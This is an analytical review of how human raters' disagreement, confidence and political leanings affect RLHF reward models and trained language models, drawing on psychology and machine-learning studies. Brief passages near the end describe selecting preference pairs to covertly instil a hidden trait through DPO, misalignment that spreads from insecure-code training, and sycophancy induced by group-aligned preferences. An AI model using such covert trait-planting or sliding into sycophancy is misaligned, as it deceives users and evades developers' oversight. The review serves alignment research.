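Ghafouri and colleagues point out that different raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive, or practical. Suppose a user is afraid of deportation. Answer A explains the legal procedure, and answer B offers reassurance and the number of a support line. A rater who looks for information will consistently choose A, and one who looks for support will consistently choose B. Both are firm in their choices, but they are measuring different things.

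If 60% of raters judge answers by how informative they are and 40% by how supportive they are, the reward model learns what looks like a mild shared preference for the more informative answer, even though every rater may be completely sure of their choice. The raters might even agree about both answers if they were asked a more precise question.

Such readings can diverge widely, as they did on one of the psychiatrists' criteria, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers," which concerned how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A colleague was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that this colleague scored 4.

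Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve, but part of it looks easier to fix. The developer could ask separately whether the answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both, though they would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary. Splitting the question would also make the strict psychiatrist's scores more useful, because someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 reveals little about which answers are better.

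Repeating items doesn't reveal whether raters interpret a criterion differently, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about what they think it means, or using statistical tests to find items that groups interpret differently. If raters read the criterion differently, the developer should rewrite it, but if they hold different values, the developer should keep the disagreement in the data.

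### Why a rater's judgment should count at all

The choice of standard depends on what raters are for, which is a philosophical dispute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles: stand-ins for the developer, sources of evidence, and people with the authority to decide.

A stand-in tries to give the answer the developer would give. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with an early model trained on human feedback, writing in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences." If the developer would score the immigration answer 50, a rater's 90 is wrong, and the developer can overrule it. This makes it clear who is responsible for the model, but it also lets a small group decide contested questions for everyone else.

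Raters' judgments can also be used as evidence, either of what a community thinks or of facts, including moral facts if there are any. Coyne puts Anthropic's early project in this category, partly because its researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Condorcet's jury theorem provides the mathematical basis for that hope. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. We can't tell which case applies from how certain the raters are, because people with strong convictions tend to see their views as facts whichever side they are on.

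But some firm views deserve extra weight as evidence. Coyne notes that people who would suffer a harm are often better placed than outsiders to foresee it. A refugee who is certain that an answer is dangerous may know something that the expert who gave it 50 does not.

If raters have authority, their judgments count because of who the raters are, even if nobody can show that the judgments are right. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater does not have this authority, but a random or representative group might if the developer agrees to respect its decisions. In that case, discarding a rater's score of 90 for being too firm would be like discarding a vote.

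One objection is that raters who answer to a company can't have independent authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that supervise the government. The comparison holds only if the company doesn't interfere with the raters, and a company could claim that the public chose a model's values while still controlling the result.

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role to suit the question. Their ratings should serve as evidence on whether a medicine's dose is correct or whether a community finds a word offensive, and raters should have authority over how a model handles political controversy. This is sensible, but an answer about immigration may contain both a statistic and a political argument, and a single harm score combines the raters' judgments of both.

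In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aggregated preferences as the training target, however representative the raters are. They argue that people want AI to be accurate and honest but often reward answers that match their own views. They therefore propose that developers train models to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's preferences decide only what those limits leave open. They acknowledge the objections that these limits reflect a particular culture and lack democratic legitimacy.

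Kazeev and Phan's proposal settles less about contested content than its title suggests. It rules out rewarding an answer that supports higher immigration with a false statistic, however many raters prefer that answer. But if both answers are accurate and honest, it leaves room for "legitimate value tradeoffs", such as how to weigh refugees' safety against local wages. A rater's firm view on that tradeoff could still be an error, a vote or evidence, depending on the role the developer has given the rater.

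## What a confidence rating measures

Some labelling projects follow each label with a question such as "How confident are you?" The answers record how sure raters feel, but raters can be sure and still be wrong or inconsistent. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), a paper on representing uncertain labels, therefore separates a rater's confidence from that rater's reliability and from disagreement between raters. Whether developers can use confidence to decide which labels to keep or discount depends on what determines raters' answers.

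### Where confidence comes from

In the 1970s the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English words such as "deep" and "shallow". They got 58% right, a little better than chance, yet they seemed to know which of their guesses were good. About 54% of the guesses they were least sure of were right, compared with 66% of those they thought reasonably likely to be right. Koriat then ran another study with many pairs that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong matches than in their right ones. They had been more confident when they chose the popular answer, which in the earlier study was usually correct.

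Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes an explanation. When people choose between two answers, a few considerations come to mind one after another, such as facts, memories, hunches and ways of reading the question. Each consideration favours one of the answers. People choose the answer that most of their considerations favour, and they feel confident to the extent that the considerations agree. In the version Koriat simulated, people draw at most seven considerations and stop early if three in a row point the same way. Every consideration counts equally, and confidence rises with an index:

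self-consistency = 1 − √(p × q)

Here p and q are the shares of considerations that favour each answer. If all the considerations agree, the index is 1. A split of six to one gives 0.65, and a split of four to three gives 0.51. People don't calculate the index. Koriat thinks they base their confidence on how much hesitation, effort and time the choice took, since all of these increase when considerations conflict.

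The model also assumes that people with similar experience draw their considerations from much the same pool. Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, give an example in which 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A, and each person draws seven and chooses the answer most of them favour. Among those who choose A, 38% have at least six considerations favouring their answer, compared with 3% of those who choose B. People who choose the popular answer are therefore surer on average, even if they don't know what anyone else chose and even if the popular answer is false.

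In this model, a person's confidence is an estimate of how likely they would be to reach the same answer with a fresh set of considerations. People mistake it for an estimate of how likely the answer is to be true.

### When the surer person is wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested the effect of always taking the surer of two people's answers. In the first of five studies, 38 people each saw two brief displays and decided which one contained an odd item. Koriat paired people of similar accuracy only on paper, so they never discussed their answers. He rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread so that a habitually confident person's answer would not always be chosen. The surer answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair. Taking the surest of three people's answers raised this to 71.88%.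 The surer answers also did better in the second study, which asked which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

In the third study, 39 such pairs of people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat deliberately included many items that most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Items | Better individual | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
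|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 82.48% | 85.87% | 79.25% |
| Most people are wrong | 26.60% | 19.87% | 31.89% |

On the misleading items, choosing the more confident of two answers was less accurate than relying on either person alone, even the less accurate person, who got 25.16% right. The less confident answers were the most accurate, but they were still usually wrong.

A fourth study found the same reversal for general knowledge. Koriat explains that the surer of two people is more likely to be right when they disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong when they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

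In the fifth study, people judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and Koriat took each person's surer answer. These answers were correct 82.54% of the time on the ordinary items, compared with an average of 81.24% across the two sessions. On the misleading items they were correct 24.06% of the time, compared with 25.00%, a difference that may be due to chance. Choosing between one person's two answers affects accuracy less than choosing between two people's answers, because one person's answers are much more alike.

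Whether a developer gains from trusting the surer rater depends on how common misleading items are. In the third study, choosing the surer answer beat the better individual by 3.39 percentage points on ordinary items but fell short by 6.73 points on misleading ones. The gain and the loss balance when about a third of the items are misleading. Most factual questions raters face are probably not misleading, so confidence may help on average. But it fails on widely believed falsehoods, which are the errors a developer would most want raters to catch. If an answer about immigration contains a false statistic that most people believe, the raters surest about it are the most likely to be wrong.

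This seems to conflict with the fact-checking study by Draws and colleagues, in which more confident workers made larger errors. But that study compared people by their average confidence, whereas Koriat removed those differences before comparing answers. The people who are surest overall can be worse judges even if each person's surest answers are usually their best.

### Opinions with no right answer

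Many preference judgments have no right answer, so confidence in them can't track accuracy. Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, asked 41 psychology students in Israel whether they were for or against 48 controversial issues, such as the death penalty and legal abortion. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and went through the list seven times over two days. Koriat and Adiv (2012) ran a similar study in which another 41 students marked each of 60 statements about society true or false six times.

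| Average confidence in | Attitudes | Beliefs about society |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer | 77.80 | 78.90 |
| The minority's answer | 62.28 | 68.68 |
| The person's own usual answer | 59.84 | 66.45 |
| The person's own unusual answer | 44.93 | 56.59 |

The last two rows cover only questions on which a person's answers varied. As the model predicts, people were surer when they gave the majority's answer and when they gave their own usual one. In the study of beliefs, people were 16.53 points more confident when they gave their usual answer, and 6.17 points more confident when they agreed with the majority. Confidence in an opinion therefore depends more on how settled the person is than on how popular the opinion is.

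Choosing between two model answers is closer to stating a personal preference. Koriat (2013) asked people to choose between pairs such as jogging and swimming, and found that they too were surer of majority choices and of their own usual ones. This doesn't seem to come from pressure to conform. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) reviewed seven such experiments and found that the gap in confidence between majority and minority answers was about as large for lines and shapes as for attitudes, beliefs and preferences. Everyone had answered alone, and few people would feel pressure to agree with strangers about the length of a line.

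These results partly support using confidence to identify stable opinions, which Ghafouri and colleagues propose to identify by repeating items. In the study of beliefs, people repeated 97% of their more confident answers and 86% of their less confident ones. But a developer who dropped the less confident half would mostly discard answers that people would give again. The students may also have remembered some of their answers, since the repeats were so close together.

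The results also show that on most questions, the answers given with the most confidence were the common ones, so giving them more weight would usually help the side that already had more raters. This complicates the view that very certain raters are outliers who pull the data away from everyone else. Still, some people in the minority may be completely sure, even if the minority's average confidence is 62. Under the model, a refugee judging an answer about asylum may feel certain of an unpopular judgment because they draw on considerations that all support it and that few other raters share.

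Koriat and Adiv checked whether politics changed the pattern by splitting the students in the attitude study into a more liberal and a more conservative half. Both halves were surer of the majority's answers, by about 14 and 17 points, and the results were similar when the researchers defined the majority separately within each half. But the halves were not strongly opposed. Scores on the 43 items that measured conservatism ranged from 12 to 31, and anyone who scored at least 19 counted as conservative. If the score is the number of conservative answers, some students in the conservative half gave liberal answers to more than half of the items. Committed partisans on opposite sides may share fewer considerations, in which case their confidence would follow the opinion of their own side.

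### Asking for confidence changes the ratings

Asking people how confident they are can change their ratings. *Rating our certainty* (Double, Pinkus and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, each with 200 people from the US and UK. Participants gave ratings on a 21-point scale, and a random half also reported their confidence from 0 to 100 after each rating. In the first experiment, people rated how much they liked 30 paintings. In the second, they rated how much they agreed with 20 statements about life, such as whether a person's appearance and birthday can reveal their fate. In the third, they estimated when paintings were made, on a scale from 1500 to 2000.

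Double and colleagues numbered the scale from −10 to 10 and measured extremity by squaring each rating, so −8 and 8 both count as 64, while 2 counts as 4.

| Task | Extremity, confidence asked | Extremity, not asked | Effect size (d) | p | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking paintings | 26.46 | 21.98 | 0.28 (more extreme) | 0.046 | 89.5 |
| Agreeing with statements | 41.90 | 36.96 | 0.29 (more extreme) | 0.039 | 80.6 |
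| Dating paintings | 22.24 | 25.44 | 0.29 (less extreme) | 0.040 | 49.3 |

Effect size here is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 to 0.3 is conventionally small. The square roots of the extremity figures give distances from the middle of the scale in points. People who reported their confidence in how much they liked paintings were typically 5.1 points from the middle, compared with 4.7 for the others. For the statements, the distances were 6.5 and 6.1. On a 100-point harm scale, differences of this size would be about 2 points.

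Ratings moved towards both ends of the scale, so the change isn't skew in itself, and average ratings did not differ detectably between the groups. But it could shift an average that is already away from the middle. If asking about confidence moved every rating 6% to 10% further from the midpoint, as these distances suggest, an answer's average harm score would rise from 70 to between 71 and 72.

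The evidence for these effects is not strong. All three p-values fall just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the effects are exactly this large, an experiment with 200 people would detect each one only about half the time, so getting three significant results took some luck. The true effects may well be smaller.

It is also unclear why the effect reversed in the third experiment. Double and colleagues suggest that the confidence question makes people stand by a first reaction when they judge by taste or opinion, but makes them more cautious when they estimate a fact. However, people were also much less sure about the dates than about their tastes (see the last column). Within each experiment, the effect did not depend detectably on how sure people tended to be about a particular painting or statement, but the researchers still suspect that confidence is part of the explanation. Alternatively,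 people may give stronger ratings because they think they should justify their confidence.

A project could ask for confidence ratings on a random subset of its items and compare the scores on those items with the scores on the rest. This would show whether asking about confidence changes the data, provided that it doesn't also affect how raters approach the other items.

### Sure ratings tend to be extreme ones

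In all three experiments, people were most confident in ratings near either end of the scale and least confident in those near the middle. Some people may choose the middle because they don't know what to think, while others think the middle is right, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Dropping low-confidence ratings would therefore remove many middle ratings, including some that people had considered carefully.

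Double and colleagues also found that the U was lopsided. People were surer about liking a painting than disliking it, and surer about agreeing with a statement than disagreeing. If raters are similarly surer that an answer is harmful than that it is harmless, keeping only the ratings they are sure of would raise the average harm score, even in a politically balanced pool. Nobody in these experiments rated harm, so this is only a possibility that developers could check.

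Raters who label emotions show a similar link. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, had three master's students label 700 English sentences as emotional or neutral. The students also rated their confidence and the strength of any emotion, both from 1 to 3. Among sentences that all three called emotional, each student's confidence rose with the strength of the emotion (correlations of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64). Agreement between the students also rose with confidence. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement, was about 0 at the lowest confidence level, 0.03 at the middle and 0.39 at the highest.

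Troiano and colleagues also tested confidence as a filter by changing "emotional" to "neutral" whenever a student was less than fully confident. The number of sentences on which all three students agreed rose from 392 to 486, but the number that all three called emotional fell from 304 to 56. Most of the subtler cases disappeared. A similar filter on harm ratings might keep the blatant insults and lose the veiled ones. Troiano and colleagues ask whether people confuse the strength of an emotion with their confidence that it is there. Raters could also confuse how severe a harm is with how confident they are that it is there.

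The link between confidence and agreement varies by task. In *Decomposing Generalization* (2019), where raters judged whether sentences describe particular events or general patterns, pairs of raters agreed more when both were confident. But in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where raters scored how subjective texts were, their confidence was almost unrelated to how far their scores differed (a correlation of −0.09, which may be due to chance).

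*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) makes the reasonable point that raters on a subjective task may be confident even when they disagree, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers weighted each vote by the rater's confidence and calculated the winning label's share of the weighted vote, which had a median of 1.00. They took this as a sign of confident agreement, but the share is 1 whenever all the raters choose the same label, even if they are guessing.

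An example from actual preference data fits Koriat's model better. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pieces of music on quality and on how well they followed the instructions. The same piece won on both criteria in 82% of 4,027 votes, and raters were more confident in those cases than when the criteria favored different pieces. Low confidence here often seems to reflect a trade-off between the criteria. A rater who finds one answer about immigration more accurate and the other more compassionate might be unsure for the same reason, and discarding that vote would hide the conflict from the developer.

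### Knowing a party's position

Confidence may be more useful when it reflects knowledge. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, had a Swiss political science graduate compare statements AI models had written on behalf of Swiss parties. The graduate chose the statement closer to the party's position and rated their familiarity with that position from 1 (a wild guess) to 5 (completely sure). To set a reference standard, the researchers discussed 40 comparisons at length with the mayor of a Swiss city and agreed on an answer to each.

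The graduate's agreement with this standard, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55 overall, 0.34 where they had less than a reasonable guess about the party's position, and 0.61 where they were at least quite sure. Because one person made all the ratings, the comparison avoids the problem that people use confidence scales differently.

A developer would hope for this result, but it comes from one rater and at most 40 comparisons, split into even smaller groups, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Leaving out ties improved kappa more than selecting the confident answers did, raising it from 0.55 to 0.84. The question was also largely factual, because people can look up a party's position on school funding. The result may therefore not carry over to value judgments.

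### One person's 80% is not another's

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, both report 80% confidence that an answer about immigration is harmful. Ana's confidence averages 90% across all her ratings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ben's averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The same 80% rating therefore indicates unusual doubt for Ana and unusual certainty for Ben.

People differ in their average confidence, and the differences last. In the attitude study, the correlation between people's average confidence in one round and in another was 0.94. On factual questions, a developer can check what the numbers mean by testing whether someone who reports 80% is right 80% of the time. Contested content has no right answers to check against, so the developer could instead test whether raters who report 80% repeat their answers 80% of the time. But the students in the attitude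 study repeated 94% of their first answers while reporting an average confidence of about 76, so they were evidently not using the scale to predict their own consistency.

Raters may also interpret the confidence question differently. In *Unpacking attitude certainty*, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) distinguish "attitude clarity" (being sure what one's view is) from "attitude correctness" (being sure that view is right). Ana might report 95 because she knows exactly how she feels. Ben might know his own feelings just as well but report 60 because he can see why others would disagree.

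What raters do just before a confidence question can also affect their answer. In an experiment described in *Forming judgments of attitude certainty, intensity, and importance*, people listed either three or seven arguments about doctor-assisted suicide before rating the strength of their attitude. Those who listed three arguments for their own view were more certain than those who listed seven. Finding seven is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that their case is weak. Asking raters for long justifications could therefore lower the confidence they report without changing their views.

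Koriat's solution is to standardise each person's ratings:

standardised confidence = M + S × (c − m) / s

Here c is the original rating, m and s are that person's own mean and standard deviation, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation used for everyone. If M is 75 and S is 10, Ana's 80 becomes 55 and Ben's 80 becomes 88. Koriat found much the same confidence gap between majority and minority answers with and without this step, so the gap doesn't arise merely because confident people tend to choose popular answers.

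Standardising removes differences in how people use the scale, but also real differences in average certainty. Suppose Ana and Ben rate only immigration prompts. Ana may average 90 because she always gives high numbers, or because she has strong moral convictions about immigration and Ben has hardly thought about it. Either way, both average 75 after standardising. Koriat's experiments can therefore show which answers a person is most certain of, but not whether very certain people skew the data in one direction.

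Some of the difference remains if the raters also judge other subjects. Suppose half of their items concern recipes, and Ana averages 85 on recipes and 95 on immigration, while Ben averages 60 on both. After standardising across all items, Ana averages 85 on immigration and Ben 75. A developer could also subtract each rater's recipe average, which gives Ana 10 points of extra certainty about immigration and Ben none. Subtracting works only if the recipe ratings reflect habit alone, because someone who is sincerely sure about everything would look the same as someone who just likes high numbers.

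Standardising has two other weaknesses. It fails for raters who always report 100, because their standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by it. These may be the raters a developer is worried about. It also can't make one person's confidence as informative as another's. In the dot experiments by Rollwage and colleagues, dogmatic people were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and rescaling their ratings would not change that.

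Even if confidence ratings were perfectly comparable across raters, they would be a poor way to find raters with strong convictions, because certainty and conviction overlap only partly. A developer would do better to ask raters directly how strong their convictions are.

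## Whether raters' leanings reach the trained model

Skewed ratings matter only if training passes the skew on to the model. Most researchers who study raters examine only the labels. But for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings and compared the results.

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read five AI-written answers to prompts about gender and rated every answer on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in total. Some prompts were insults, and the model that wrote the answers had no safety filtering, so many answers were offensive. They told the model to write some answers as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and others with empathy or a focus on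 equality.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
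| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

These are changes in odds, so the gaps in percentages are smaller. If 40% of liberals agree that an answer is emotionally aware, their odds of agreeing are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Odds 27% higher are 0.85, so about 46% of conservatives would agree. (The paper's abstract mistakenly reports the sensitivity result, 27.9%, as the one for emotional awareness.) Conservatives and liberals did not differ detectably on toxicity, unlike the raters of anti-Black posts whom Sap and colleagues studied.

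### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each copy on one group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers, giving each answer a 0 or 1 for emotional awareness and a number from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

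Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, which is about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar (0.046). Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

The political gap is large compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083, and the difference between training on liberals' ratings and training on conservatives' ratings was more than half that. The gender gap was about a seventh of the total reduction in toxicity.

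However, developers rarely train on one side alone. In this study, 587 people called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 208 conservative or rather conservative, and 300 chose the centre. If each group's influence is proportional to its size and centrists fall halfway between the two sides, a model trained on this pool would score just under 0.01 higher than one trained on a balanced pool, or roughly one more emotionally aware answer in a hundred.

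It is less clear what the models learned from each group. Conservatives rated the same answers higher for emotional awareness, so perhaps they were easier to satisfy. Rating every answer slightly higher wouldn't by itself change what DPO learns, because DPO learns from comparisons and the group would still prefer the same answers. Either the groups ranked some answers differently, or the way the researchers turned ratings into pairs let a tendency to rate everything higher affect the result.

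Conservatives' ratings may also have been noisier, so the models may have learned less from them. On toxicity, conservatives agreed with each other a little less than liberals did (0.33 against 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But noise can't easily explain the racial gap, because Black raters agreed with each other more than White raters did (0.44 against 0.35) and the models trained on Black raters' ratings still scored lower.

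The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. If its standard is closer to liberals' than to conservatives', it will favour the models trained on liberals' ratings, even if conservatives would prefer the other models. The experiment is good evidence that a difference between groups of raters can reach a model, but it can't show whose feedback was better.

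The political gap did not detectably carry over to toxicity (p = 0.50), nor did the gender gap to emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Ali and colleagues conclude that a group's preferences enter a model without causing unintended changes elsewhere. That conclusion is too broad, because they checked only one other quality in each case and did not test the models' political opinions.

Training on ratings of one quality also changed others. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did. Training on emotional awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.15. The differences between groups, however, appeared only in the quality they had rated.

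### Different ways of pooling the same ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained models on toxicity ratings pooled under five different rules. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed on about 85% of the answers. The last column shows roughly how many labels each rule leaves, estimated from these figures.

| Rule | Change in toxicity | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
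| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 | About 260 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken training by suppressing minority views. But consensus filtering discarded about 85% of the answers, so its poor result may mostly reflect a lack of data. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity slightly more than averaging did, but it also gave the models about three times as many labels.

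The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer because both leave one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity much more than majority voting did. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Their majority vote was therefore often just one rater's rating chosen at random, which may be why it did little better than keeping one rater's rating.

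These results can't show which rule represents raters best, because a less toxic model isn't necessarily closer to its raters' views. They do suggest that strong ratings have some influence of their own. When the researchers merged the five-point scale into three categories, which removed the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225. With two categories it shrank to 0.198, although that version also dropped all neutral ratings and so had less data.

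The training algorithm made a bigger difference. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020. The same raters can therefore have a strong or a barely noticeable effect on a model, depending on the algorithm.

### Broad political shifts from 200 answers

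*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports a much broader effect. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on answers to the same 200 economics questions. One version learned from right-leaning answers, which favoured free markets and low public spending, and the other from left-leaning answers. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers in dry academic prose without mentioning parties or politicians, and the researchers checked that they were factually defensible.

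They then asked the models about other subjects. A judge model placed each answer on a political scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated:

shift = average score after training − average score before training

Outside economics, the average shift was −0.186 for the right-leaning version and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. The models' answers changed on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holiday planning, but hardly at all on control questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Asked whether to turn left or right at a fork in the road, the original model chose right 45% of the time, the right-leaning version 49% and the left-leaning version 36%.

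Training data with a more ordinary purpose had similar effects. Answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the shift. Fifty pieces of workplace advice that attributed individual complaints to wider social structures moved the model almost as far left as the economics answers did.

The shifts were much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google (−0.04 and +0.09). On a separate set of US survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score changed little, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

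The trained models also gave more extreme answers to leading questions. The right-leaning version's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left views. Part of the change therefore seems to be a greater tendency to go along with the question, rather than a shift in ideology.

Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data weakened the effect. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, which was still detectable in all ten political and cultural categories. The right-leaning version's shift remained detectable in only two. Preference data for a general chatbot probably contain far more than one ordinary item for each political one, so they may weaken a political lean further.

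Above all, this experiment involved no raters. The models imitated complete answers instead of learning from choices between two answers. Every answer in each partisan set also leaned the same way, which would rarely happen with human ratings.

A small exploratory experiment used preference data from real people and found almost no political effect. The researchers took conversations from PRISM in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies. They used DPO to train four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 comparisons from raters in one of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico).

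No copy matched opinion survey answers from its own country reliably better than those from other countries. All four, including the ones trained on Chilean and Mexican raters, came closest to American and British opinion. The American and British copies differed most clearly in style; for example, one used more colons and the other more question marks. The model was small and trained on few comparisons, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

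### Why some effects spread

The consistency of the training data could explain much of the contrast. When 200 answers all reflect one economic outlook, a model can fit them by taking on the character of someone with that outlook, who would also have views on crime and the environment. Graham and colleagues think this is part of the explanation but consider the cause unsettled. They note that showing the original model five of the economics answers in a prompt also tended to move it in the same direction, but less on topics outside economics.

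Research on harmful training data fits this explanation. According to slides by Soligo (2025), models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports developed very similar internal changes (cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). Subtracting one model's change also improved the behaviour of models trained on the other datasets. Models can learn the narrow task alone, but ordinary training tends to produce the general change.

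In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, liberals often disagreed with other liberals, and conservatives with other conservatives, so no single character would have fitted either group's ratings well.

Preference data can pass on a trait that none of the answers mentions, if someone selects the pairs carefully enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores ordinary preference pairs by how well they fit a trait set by a hidden prompt, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. DPO training on these pairs strengthened the trait in five models, compared with training on randomly chosen pairs. Human raters select answers far less precisely, but raters who share a firm conviction and apply it to every item would come closer than raters who waver.

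In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was weaker on questions further from the training material, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models on preference pairs in which the chosen answer took the Democratic or the Republican side of a survey question. The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In two cases, each model's reply took the same side as its training data had on the most similar survey question. The researchers picked these cases from 200 posts as illustrations, so the cases show that political preferences can affect personal advice, but not how often this happens.

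Ali and colleagues checked whether ratings of emotional awareness affected toxicity, whereas Graham and colleagues checked whether economic views affected other political views. Ali and colleagues might therefore have missed a shift to the left on taxation in a model trained on liberals' ratings.

These differences suggest that a few very certain raters on each side of an issue would probably have little effect beyond the topics they rated. But a large group that chose the same political side across many prompts could plausibly affect a model's answers on subjects that none of them had rated.

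### The starting model's own leanings

Even a clear preference among raters doesn't fully determine what a model does, because the model already favours some answers before preference training begins. Because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the usual mathematical description of RLHF gives, for two answers A and B:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

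Here β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Suppose the starting model would write A, an answer in favour of higher immigration, 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. If 60% of raters prefer B, A's reward is 0.41 lower than B's. With β at 1, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1, and the trained model still writes A 73% of the time, although most raters preferred B. With β at 5, the odds fall to about 0.5 to 1, and it writes A only about 35% of the time.

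The starting model can also affect the reward, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored possible one-word answers.

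Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love".

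Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma models that the reward models were built from, even before those models were trained to follow instructions. Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than Gemma did in all 21 pairings of the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The researchers also trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether raters' choices would erase the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap between Llama and Gemma, and reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both at that point.

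One-word answers are a crude test of values, and preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't a political position. But the experiment changes only the starting model and keeps the raters' choices fixed, so it separates the two influences. It may also explain why the copies trained on Chilean and Mexican raters remained closer to American and British opinion. Their 600 comparisons may have been far too few to change what the model had already learned.

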